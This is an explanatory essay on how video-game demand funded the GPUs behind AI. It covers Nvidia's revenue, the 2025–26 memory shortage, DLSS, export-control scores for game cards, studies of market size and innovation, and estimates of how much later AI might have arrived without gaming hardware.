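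Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, leaving about $8.2 billion for everything else (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

Gaming revenue could no longer cover Nvidia's research and development. In the quarter to April 2026 the company spent $6.3 billion on it, nearly as much as its Edge Computing revenue. But the graphics division, which also sells workstation chips, still made an operating profit of $9.2 billion on sales of $22.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The profit figure depends partly on how Nvidia divides the cost of shared engineering between graphics and computing.

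Nvidia's customers have also become fewer and larger. No customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% and another for 14%, although some direct customers build servers for other companies. In the quarter to July 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $48.7 billion of data-centre products and all other customers bought $40.3 billion, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*.

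### How much AI computing companies have sold

When chip prices change, revenue grows faster or slower than computing power, so Epoch AI converts sales into the number of H100 GPUs with the same computing power. Its data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) reported a total equivalent to over 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI later estimated that the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

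Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and the data did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

A growing share of this computing runs on chips that have little to do with graphics, such as Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs and helps design them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

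### High-bandwidth memory leaves the game card

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) moved from game cards to AI hardware, and AI demand then caused a shortage of it. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a $649 game card from 2015, was the first graphics card with HBM, which AMD had developed with the Korean company SK Hynix. Ordinary graphics memory sits on the circuit board around the processor and sends data quickly over a few hundred connections. HBM chips are stacked and joined by vertical wires, and the stacks sit so close to the processor that designers can fit in thousands of connections. Each connection can therefore run more slowly, which saves power.

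The Fury X had four stacks with 1,024 connections each. Every connection carried a billion bits a second:

4 × 1,024 × 1 billion bits = 4,096 billion bits, or 512 billion bytes, a second

AMD's previous top single-processor card had 512 memory connections, each carrying five billion bits a second, for a total of 320 billion bytes a second. The Fury X held only four gigabytes, less than some competing cards, and its HBM stacks were expensive to assemble. AMD used HBM in a few more gaming cards, then returned to ordinary graphics memory for its main new cards in 2019. HBM's first product was a gaming card, but players did not buy enough HBM to pay for its later development.

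AI companies had more use for fast memory, because a basic language model reads nearly all its weights again for each word it writes. The Fury X's memory was fast enough to read 70 billion one-byte weights about seven times a second, though it was too small to hold them. Rubin's memory, at 19.2 trillion bytes a second, is fast enough to read them about 270 times a second.

HBM uses much more factory capacity than ordinary memory. Micron, one of the three companies that make nearly all advanced memory, has said that a gigabyte of HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard computer memory. The chips need room for the vertical wires and extra connections, and a single fault can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers works with a probability of 99%, the whole stack works with a probability of

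0.99¹² = 89%

so the manufacturer loses 11% of its stacks, including the good chips in them.

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At Micron's three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could have made 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 personal computers with 16 gigabytes each. The wafers used for the HBM in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs could have supplied almost 3,900 such computers. The rack also contains up to 54 terabytes of low-power memory, a type developed for phones. That is as much as 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each would use.

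By late 2025, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they expected to make in 2026. An AI chip company with enough processors could still lack the memory to finish its GPUs.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory makers were badly prepared for the rise in demand. They had lost billions of dollars in 2023, when phone and computer sales were weak, and had cut production and investment. A new factory takes years to build. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for as many as 900,000 wafers of memory a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world production. Although these were not orders, they gave other buyers reason to secure supplies quickly.

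Samsung raised the price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, a 60% increase, Reuters reported. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026.

Manufacturers moved production to the customers who paid most. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand, and use the supply for larger customers, mainly in data centres.

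AI companies can afford increases in memory prices more easily than phone makers can. If memory costs $5 more per gigabyte, a phone with 8 gigabytes costs $40 more to make, a fifth of the price of a $200 phone. A GPU with 288 gigabytes costs $1,440 more, or about 4% of an assumed price of $35,000. The phone company has to raise its price, fit less memory or make fewer cheap phones, while the GPU's buyer may hardly change its order.

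In February 2026 the research company IDC forecast that phone sales would fall by 12.9% that year, to about 1.1 billion units, and that the average price would rise by 14% to $523. It expected makers of cheap phones to suffer most.

The shortage reached consoles too. Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, said in February 2026 that it had to reconsider the release date and price of its Steam Machine console because memory and storage had become scarce and expensive. In April Sony raised the American price of the standard PlayStation 5 from $550 to $650, five and a half years after launch, though consoles normally get cheaper with age, as the PlayStation 3 did. Sony blamed general economic pressure, so memory was probably only part of the reason.

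The clearest evidence for game cards comes from AMD. Its gaming revenue fell by 31% to $779 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to 黑白 (2026) in *游戏玩家无人在意！AMD游戏收入暴跌31% NV早不再单列*. AMD attributed the fall mainly to smaller orders for console chips, because the current consoles are near the end of their lives. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said sales of game cards had also declined because more expensive components had raised their prices and reduced demand. AMD expected another double-digit fall in gaming revenue in the second half of the year. Meanwhile, its data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion.

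Nvidia's figures are harder to interpret. Its gaming revenue fell 13% from the previous quarter, to $3.7 billion, in the quarter to January 2026, the last in which it reported gaming separately. Nvidia attributed the fall to normal changes in retailers' stocks after the holidays, but warned that short supplies would hold gaming back in the following quarters. Revenue from Edge Computing, the category that now includes gaming, has since risen, but higher card prices or sales of other products could explain that.

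Game cards and AI chips compete for TSMC's wafers as well as for memory. Nvidia's largest Blackwell game processor covers about 7.5 square centimetres and went into a card with a list price of $1,999. A Blackwell GPU for data centres has two pieces of silicon, each about 8 square centimetres. At an assumed price of $35,000, each piece brings in $17,500, though some of that pays for HBM. When TSMC cannot supply enough wafers for both, Nvidia earns far more by making the AI chip.

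Computers in general also became more expensive. In November 2026, American prices for computers and accessories were rising at an annualised rate of 25%, according to a headline in EconoTimes. Memory prices are probably one of the main causes, but tariffs and other costs affect computer prices too.

AI spending may eventually make memory cheaper for players, because memory makers are using the money to build factories. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in 2027. If AI companies then buy less than manufacturers planned for, consumers could get plenty of cheap memory, as they did in 2023. Until then, AI spending makes hardware more expensive for players, whose own spending around 2010 made it cheaper for researchers, a much smaller group.

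### What DLSS computes

AI research does benefit players through software. In 2018 Nvidia put tensor cores into its RTX 20 series of game cards and introduced Deep Learning Super Sampling, or DLSS, to make use of them. The game draws a small picture and a neural network turns it into a large one. The first version often produced blurred images and needed training for each game. In 2020 Nvidia replaced it with a network that worked for all games and used information from earlier frames:

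1. The game draws the scene at low resolution. It shifts the camera by a fraction of a pixel each time, so that successive frames capture slightly different details.
2. It tells DLSS how far each point is from the camera and how it has moved since the previous frame.
3. DLSS takes its own previous large picture and moves every part of it to where it should now be.
4. The network combines this picture with the new, smaller one. It has to detect where old details are no longer valid, for example because a character has stepped aside and exposed the wall behind.

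A 4K screen has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. In a common setting, the game draws only 1,920 × 1,080, or about 2.1 million pixels, and a neural network generates the other three quarters.

Suppose that drawing a full 4K frame takes 20 milliseconds, 4 of them for work that does not depend on the number of pixels. The remaining 16 fall to 4 at the lower resolution. If the network takes 1.5 milliseconds, the total is

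4 + 4 + 1.5 = 9.5 milliseconds

and the card can show 105 frames a second instead of 50. The saving is largest in games that do a lot of work for each pixel, such as tracing rays of light.

Later versions also create whole frames. DLSS 4, released in 2025, can insert three between each pair of frames the game draws. With the upscaling above, the game then calculates a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of four, or one pixel in 16. Motion looks smoother, but the game does not react faster to the player. It may react slightly later, because DLSS needs the next real frame before it can show the ones in between. It is therefore unfair to compare one card's frame rate with this feature to another card's without it.

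DLSS 4 also replaced the convolutional network used for upscaling with a transformer, the design behind language models. Bryan Catanzaro, who helped train neural networks on 12 gaming GPUs at Stanford, now leads this research at Nvidia. He said in 2025 that a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs had been running DLSS work continuously for six years. Players alone could not easily have paid for such a machine, but Nvidia also needed machines like it for its AI business.

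In 2026 Nvidia released DLSS 4.5, which varies the number of inserted frames as a game runs, and previewed DLSS 5. DLSS 5 uses a neural network guided by the game's 3D scene to add realistic lighting and materials, so it changes how the game looks instead of only reducing rendering work.

Without AI research, players would still have had some upscaling. AMD's upscaler, released in 2021, followed rules written by programmers until AMD switched to a neural network in 2025 to improve image quality. DLSS also helps Nvidia justify putting tensor cores in game cards, so students who buy a card for games get a chip that can train small neural networks.

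### How Nvidia keeps game cards out of data centres

A company that sells similar chips to gamers and AI companies has to keep the AI companies from buying the cheaper gaming product. In 2017, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti game card cost $699 and performed about 11.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or $62 per trillion. Nvidia's V100 data-center card, at an assumed price of $9,000, cost about $570 per trillion. Its tensor cores cost about $72 per trillion 16-bit operations, so only customers who could use them got close to the game card's value for money.

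At the end of that year, Nvidia added a condition to the licence for the software that runs its GeForce cards. The software was now "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. A university could still put GeForce cards in its researchers' desktop computers, but a cloud company could not rent out racks of them without breaking the licence. Nvidia said the cards were not designed for continuous use in crowded server rooms. That is a reasonable technical concern, but it does not explain the exemption for miners, who ran cards day and night.

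Hardware differences probably matter more today. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, has 24 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink connection to other GPUs, so it is a poor choice for training a large model across many of them. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and fast links but can barely render a game, because only two of its 66 pairs of processor groups can process graphics.

### Export rules and the RTX 4090

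The American government had to draw its own line between games and AI when it restricted chip sales to China. Its first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with slower links, so in October 2023 the government dropped that part of the test. It now calculates a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

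The number of bits is there because a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 660 trillion with 8-bit ones. Both give almost the same score:

660.6 × 8 = 5,285

The limit is 4,800. A $1,599 gaming card came under the same rule as the A100, although it lacked the links that suit the A100 to large clusters. The government's concern had some basis, since news reports described factories in China removing the card's processor and mounting it on boards that fit into servers.

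Nvidia then designed slightly slower cards for Chinese players:

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, data centre | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| RTX 4090, games | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090 D, games, for China | 588 | 8 | about 4,700 |
| RTX 5090, games | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D, games, for China | 1,188 | 4 | about 4,750 |
| H200, data centre | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
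| Blackwell, data centre | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 |

A score of 4,800 or more still brings a game card under the controls. Data-centre chips with lower scores can also need a licence if they pack a lot of computing power into a small area, but the rule exempts game cards from this test. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy for China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's score is below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6.5 trillion bytes a second, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States. The H200 qualifies for this review, but Blackwell does not.

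The change did not immediately restore Nvidia's Chinese business. In February and May 2026, Nvidia left Chinese sales of data-centre processors out of its forecasts for the following quarter. Chinese authorities had also discouraged companies from buying some of its chips. Nvidia reported that its revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, had already fallen from $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026.

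A fixed limit affects more game cards as they get faster. The RTX 4090 exceeded it by 10% and the RTX 5090 by 40%. Mid-range cards will reach the current limit of 4,800 within a few generations, and the government will then have to raise it or control a product that millions of players buy.

### Who finally pays

AI is the largest market for advanced chips, but sales of AI products do not yet cover what companies spend on those chips. Much of the money comes from older businesses. Microsoft sells office software, Amazon runs an online shop and rents out ordinary servers, and Google and Meta sell adverts. Managers choose to invest profits from these businesses in AI chips, so the businesses' customers indirectly pay for them.

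Even those profits are no longer enough to cover capital spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Alphabet's results for that quarter fit the forecast. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. In 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of outside finance for a data centre in Louisiana. The investment company Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture with Meta, which agreed to rent the buildings. Meta's rent will repay the lenders, and for now the money for that rent comes mostly from advertisers.

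AI developers depend more directly on investors. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the expected revenue, so the plan relied on very fast growth, outside money or both.

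Nvidia is one of these investors. In the quarter to April 2026 it spent $18.6 billion on shares and other securities that are not publicly traded. It also recorded $15.9 billion in gains on its shareholdings, which is why its net profit of $58.3 billion was higher than its operating profit. Some of the companies it invests in are also customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

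Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's money can come back to it as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a company that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost Nvidia $250 million to make, so it has in effect exchanged them for shares nominally worth $1 billion. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has lost that $250 million. But if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips, it has given up the full $1 billion. During a shortage, the investment therefore puts the full $1 billion at risk and adds no sales, because Nvidia could have sold the chips elsewhere. If demand from other customers weakens, the same deal makes Nvidia's sales look healthier than they are.

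*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers and customers had also grown large, reaching $540 billion by November 2026. Investors had become more cautious by then. Nvidia's market value fell from $5.5 trillion to $3.72 trillion in a month, according to *Nvidia's October quarter earnings hit $115.8B, up 103%* (Takahashi, 2026). A general sell-off of AI shares and Huang's resignation both contributed to the fall, so it is not a clean measure of confidence in AI spending.

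If investors and lenders withdrew, companies would still have the chips and factories they had already paid for. AI researchers could rent GPUs more cheaply, and players would probably benefit from lower memory prices. After the mining booms, players could buy miners' old cards for their home computers, but they would gain little from used AI chips such as the H100, which has no port for a monitor.

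## How much outside demand sped AI up: measurements and counterfactuals

Until well into the 2010s, buyers outside AI paid for most of the computing that AI researchers used. Estimating how many years this saved requires knowing how strongly a larger market speeds up invention and what researchers would have done if suitable chips had cost far more. Economists have measured the effect of market size in several other industries, with mixed results.

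### Do larger markets cause more invention?

In the 1960s the economist Jacob Schmookler counted American patents for equipment used in up to 23 industries, including railways, glass and sugar. The number of patents was roughly proportional to how much each industry invested. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in patents. Schmookler thought that technical knowledge determined which companies could invent, and that demand determined which customers they invented for.

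Scherer, an economist at Northwestern University, repeated the test with a broader sample. Four students read 15,112 patents that 443 large American companies had received in 1976 and 1977, and recorded which industries would use each invention. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for only 54% of the differences in the number of equipment patents. In a logarithmic fit, an industry that invested twice as much attracted about 61% more patents. Demand accounted for less than 20% of the differences in the number of patents for new materials.

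Neither study establishes that demand came first. Better products also create larger markets, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs did once researchers had found that GPUs could train neural networks. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed other studies that credited demand with most innovation and found many of their conclusions invalid. Those earlier studies used "demand" so loosely that it could cover almost any influence on an inventor. Economists define demand as how much people will buy at each price, which is much narrower than need. In 1990, for example, hospitals needed better image recognition, but nobody could sell it to them at any price.

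Mowery and Rosenberg thought that both demand and technical knowledge were essential. They also criticized the omission of basic research and the confusion of invention with the spread of existing inventions, according to AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*.

A convincing test needs a market that grows for reasons unrelated to its products. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used drug markets, which grow and shrink as the American population ages. They worked out how much people of each age spent on each category of drug. Holding those amounts fixed, they calculated how each market would change as the baby boomers grew older, a change that new drugs could hardly have caused.

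Their theory also explains why a small market may get no innovation at all. Let δ be the number of better products that a dollar of research yields on average, π the yearly profit from owning the best product, and r the interest rate. Companies enter until a dollar of research returns only a dollar, so owning the best product is worth V = 1/δ. The owner's yearly return, rV, equals the profit minus the expected loss from being overtaken. If n better products appear each year,

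rV = π − nV

n = δπ − r

Suppose one new product takes $1 billion of research on average and the interest rate is 10%. A market with $600 million in yearly profit then gets 0.5 new products a year, and one with $300 million gets 0.2. A market with $100 million or less gets none, because the research earns no more than the interest on the money. Makers of neural network chips in the early 1990s were probably in that position.

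Acemoglu and Linn counted drugs approved in the United States and found that a 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding copies of existing ones. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales. The extra drugs may have been less useful than the earlier ones.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a 1% larger market yields only about 0.25% more new drugs. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D expanded prescription drug insurance for older Americans.

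These estimates have very different implications for GPUs. Suppose that without video game players, the market for fast parallel chips had been a hundredth of its actual size. If innovation is proportional to sales, it would have slowed to a hundredth of its actual rate. Under the estimate by Dubois and colleagues, it would have continued at about a third of its actual rate, since 100 to the power of −0.25 is 0.32. Neither study covered markets that shrank anywhere near that much, so both are weak evidence about which outcome is more likely.

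### Intel, AMD and diminishing returns

Evidence from computer chips suggests that each extra dollar buys less progress. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) fitted a model of Intel and AMD to prices, sales and chip performance from 1993 to 2004. They simulated the market without AMD and found that Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster than the two companies did together.

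Processors do not wear out, and in 2004, 82% of PC buyers were replacing an old machine, so Intel had to make its new chips better than those its customers already owned. If Intel had been a monopolist, it could also have charged about 50% more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable. Graphics companies face the same pressure, and new games give players a reason to replace cards that still work.

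In the model too, two competing companies both innovate faster when more first-time buyers arrive. But the simulations also imply steeply diminishing returns to research spending. A planner who wants the best result for society spends $6.67 billion a quarter on research, four times the $1.67 billion a monopolist spends, and progress is only 39% faster.

These results come from a model, not from observations of real companies. If graphics chips behaved similarly, doubling the number of video game players in 2005 would have brought better graphics cards only slightly sooner. But with no players at all, there might have been too little money for any company to start.

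### How fast chips improved

Epoch AI collected speeds and prices for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that appeared in well-known machine learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference is not statistically significant, and may be partly due to laboratories choosing better cards as their budgets grew.

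Del Sozzo and colleagues took the maximum speeds of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. Speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years. Release prices rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. The price data are weak because large customers negotiate privately and about a third of the GPUs had no usable price.

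Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by the money buyers spent on them. The data cover 24 chips, including Google's and Amazon's, and chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. To compare performance across number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each number, as the American export rules do.

| Chips | Period | Measure per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
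|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
| AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | speed × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Only the last row adjusts prices for inflation throughout. All the figures use theoretical maximum speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

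Few studies compare game cards directly with chips for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) comes closest, comparing 47 chips used in AI experiments with 1,948 other GPUs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the AI chips gave less speed per dollar than the other GPUs. The best value among the AI chips was a game card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

That comparison understates the performance of data-centre chips, because 32-bit figures leave out the chips' main advantage, tensor cores. On average, AI chips with tensor cores ran about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At the usual pace of improvement, an eightfold gain takes about seven years.

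### Did progress quicken when AI became the main buyer?

The rise in growth from 33% to 49% a year in the table may not reflect a real speedup, because the two figures measure different things and the newer one covers only three years. In those three years, speed per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval for the 49% average runs from 36% to 66%.

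A longer comparison shows no acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip from 2025, delivers 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI. That is also a gain of 49% a year, although most of Nvidia's revenue came from video game players at the start of those nine years and nearly all of it came from AI companies at the end.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the speed of Nvidia's leading GPUs grew by 51% a year from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, and by 42% a year from the H100 to Rubin in 2026. If we instead take each chip's best format and multiply its speed by the number of bits, growth rose from 51% a year in the first period to 72% in the second, because Rubin is so fast in 4-bit arithmetic. AI money therefore sped up progress noticeably only for work that can be done with very low-precision numbers.

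The largest single jump in speed came while Nvidia still earned most of its money from games. The P100 performed 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the V100, a year later, performed 125 trillion. Nvidia added tensor cores to the V100 for AI, which suggests that expected demand can matter more than current sales. Acemoglu and Linn similarly found that drug companies prepared for population changes years before they happened. Demand from cryptocurrency miners was much harder to predict, which may be why mining booms did not visibly change the pace of chip design.

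Del Sozzo and colleagues name AI's demand for computing as the main driver of recent progress, but they fit a single trend to all 18 years and do not test whether the trend changed. They found that the fastest GPU of each year improved by 68.7% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly less than Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s. So the progress that office workers and households paid for then was at least as fast as the progress AI companies pay for now. But transistors were easier to improve then, so AI companies may be paying to keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

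High demand also raises prices, so in the short run some of the money that AI companies spend on chips goes to the seller's profit instead of buying more computing. Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI valued the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's profit.

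### Cheaper chips or larger budgets?

The computing used to train a model equals the money spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. Because the two multiply, their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale:

share from cheaper hardware = ln(growth in computing per dollar) / ln(growth in computing)

If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.35-fold, close to the long-run trend for GPUs, the share is

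ln 1.35 / ln 4.5 = 0.30 / 1.50 = 20%

The other 80% comes from spending, which has to grow by a factor of 4.5 / 1.35, or 3.3, each year.

Newer figures give a slightly larger share for hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that computing for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With chips improving by 49% a year, cheaper hardware accounts for about 25% of that growth, or 19% to 31% given the confidence interval for the 49%. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the chip improvement, that implies 5.2-fold growth (3.5 × 1.49), which only approximately matches the fivefold estimate because the series cover different years and developers also train for longer.

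Fivefold yearly growth multiplies computing by 3,125 over five years. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 7 and larger budgets a factor of about 425. If chips had stopped improving but budgets had grown as before, developers would have needed 6.6 years instead of five to reach the same level of computing. Slowing chip factories, as Gwern considered, would directly affect only the factor of about 7 from cheaper hardware.

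The shares were very different in earlier decades. In the 1990s, when AI researchers' budgets per machine were roughly flat, nearly all the growth in computing power came from cheaper hardware, and buyers outside AI had paid for its development. Outside demand therefore mattered most when AI research had little funding.

The split also understates how much cheap hardware raised later budgets, because its formula treats spending and prices as independent. Investors put money into AI because earlier models worked, and researchers had trained many of those models on inexpensive gaming graphics cards.

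### How long AI would have waited without game cards

The experiments of 2012 and 2013 with Google's thousand machines and Stanford's three suggest a gap in cost of about fifty to one. If computing halves in price every two years and a laboratory's budget stays the same, it can afford the same experiment after

log₂ 50 × 2 years = 5.6 × 2 years = 11.3 years

On this estimate, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 would have had to wait until about 2023.

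Few laboratories would have kept their budgets fixed for so long. If the budget grows by a factor b each year and computing per dollar by a factor p, the delay for a cost gap G is

delay = ln G / (ln p + ln b)

The table assumes prices halve every two years, so p is 1.41. It also includes a tenfold gap, because the cards account for only part of the fiftyfold difference.

| Growth of budgets | Delay with a 50-fold gap | Delay with a 10-fold gap |
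|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Doubling every two years | 5.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.5-fold a year, as for training since 2020 | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |

A single large increase in spending would also have helped. If the computer that trained the ImageNet network cost $3,000, the same work at fifty times the price would have cost $150,000, which is a lot for a doctoral student but not for a large company. Google already had its thousand machines, so the delay there might have been short if someone had chosen the right experiment.

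If hardware had been expensive, fewer groups could have afforded to try ideas that seemed unpromising. The field might then have taken longer to discover what large networks could do, even after some groups could afford the computing.

Other parallel chips could have shortened the delay. Engineers and film studios already paid for graphics workstations, oil companies wanted faster simulations, and university groups had built stream processors. Suppose such a chip matched a $500 game card in speed, had a fixed cost of $80 million and cost another $100 each to make. With 10,000 buyers, each chip would cost $8,100, about 16 times as much as the card, and the delay at constant budgets would be eight years instead of eleven. With 100,000 buyers, each chip would cost $900, and the delay would be less than two years.

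The estimate may be too low because, without GPUs, researchers would have depended on ordinary processors, which may have improved more slowly than assumed. At the 8% a year that Thompson and Spanuth took from a disputed price index, a fiftyfold gain would take 51 years. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that processor speed per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which implies a delay of 13 years at constant budgets. Processor makers were also adding more cores and wider arithmetic circuits, which suit neural networks better than they suit most office programs.

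Eleven years is therefore best read as an upper estimate, unless ordinary processors had stagnated and nobody had built an alternative. If budgets grew moderately and the gap was between tenfold and fiftyfold, a delay of roughly three to six years seems more plausible for the field as a whole. AI today would probably be behind by less than that. Researchers who started later could have progressed faster, because phone buyers would still have paid for better factories and collections of text and images would still have grown.

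### The hardware lottery

Outside demand may also have changed the kind of AI that researchers developed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that runs badly on existing machines can look like a failure, and researchers may then abandon it for decades.

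Neural networks seem to fit this description, since backpropagation was already more than twenty years old when Cireşan and colleagues used it to set their record on a gaming graphics card.

Hardware also speeds up some neural networks more than others. In the Stanford tests of 2009, a video game graphics card sped up large networks with connections between all neurons by as much as 73 times, but networks with only local connections by about 10 times. Suppose an ordinary processor performs operations equally fast for both kinds, and a local network needs only a fifth as many to learn the same task. The local network would then learn five times as fast as the fully connected one on the processor, but take about 46% longer on the card. A researcher who owned such a card could reasonably choose the fully connected network, even though it needs more operations.

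Later chips also work best on dense blocks of numbers. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, but only when every group of four numbers contains at least two zeros. This doubles their maximum speed. A network in which 90% of the weights are zero could in principle skip 90% of its multiplications, but this feature lets it skip at most half.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised, because unusual ideas would become more expensive to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to the transformer. Chip companies now optimise their products for transformers, which may put alternatives such as text diffusion at a disadvantage. A text diffusion model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. *Beyond Moore's Law* also points out that suitable hardware can speed up a field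 by concentrating effort on methods that already work.

The hardware lottery is hard to test because nobody can observe how well a neglected idea would have worked on hardware designed for it. If every failure could be blamed on hardware, the theory would explain nothing. Expert systems are a useful counterexample, since much faster machines never brought them comparable success.

The lottery metaphor also exaggerates the role of luck. Fetching numbers from memory is slow, so methods that reuse each number many times have an advantage on any chip. Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 and Google's TPU both used grids of multipliers, though neither was built for graphics. Even without video games, engineers would probably have favoured networks built on large matrix multiplications.

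Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on research into language models, recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available. This gets the methods ready and gives manufacturers a reason to build the chips. Nvidia's tensor cores show that such influence is possible, though neural networks had already proved their value on hardware made for games. It is much harder to raise money for an idea that needs a new chip before it can produce any impressive result.

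Players therefore probably had the most influence on details such as how much memory a card had, which number formats it supported and how large a network could be. AI companies now make most of these choices themselves and order chips for the models they already sell.
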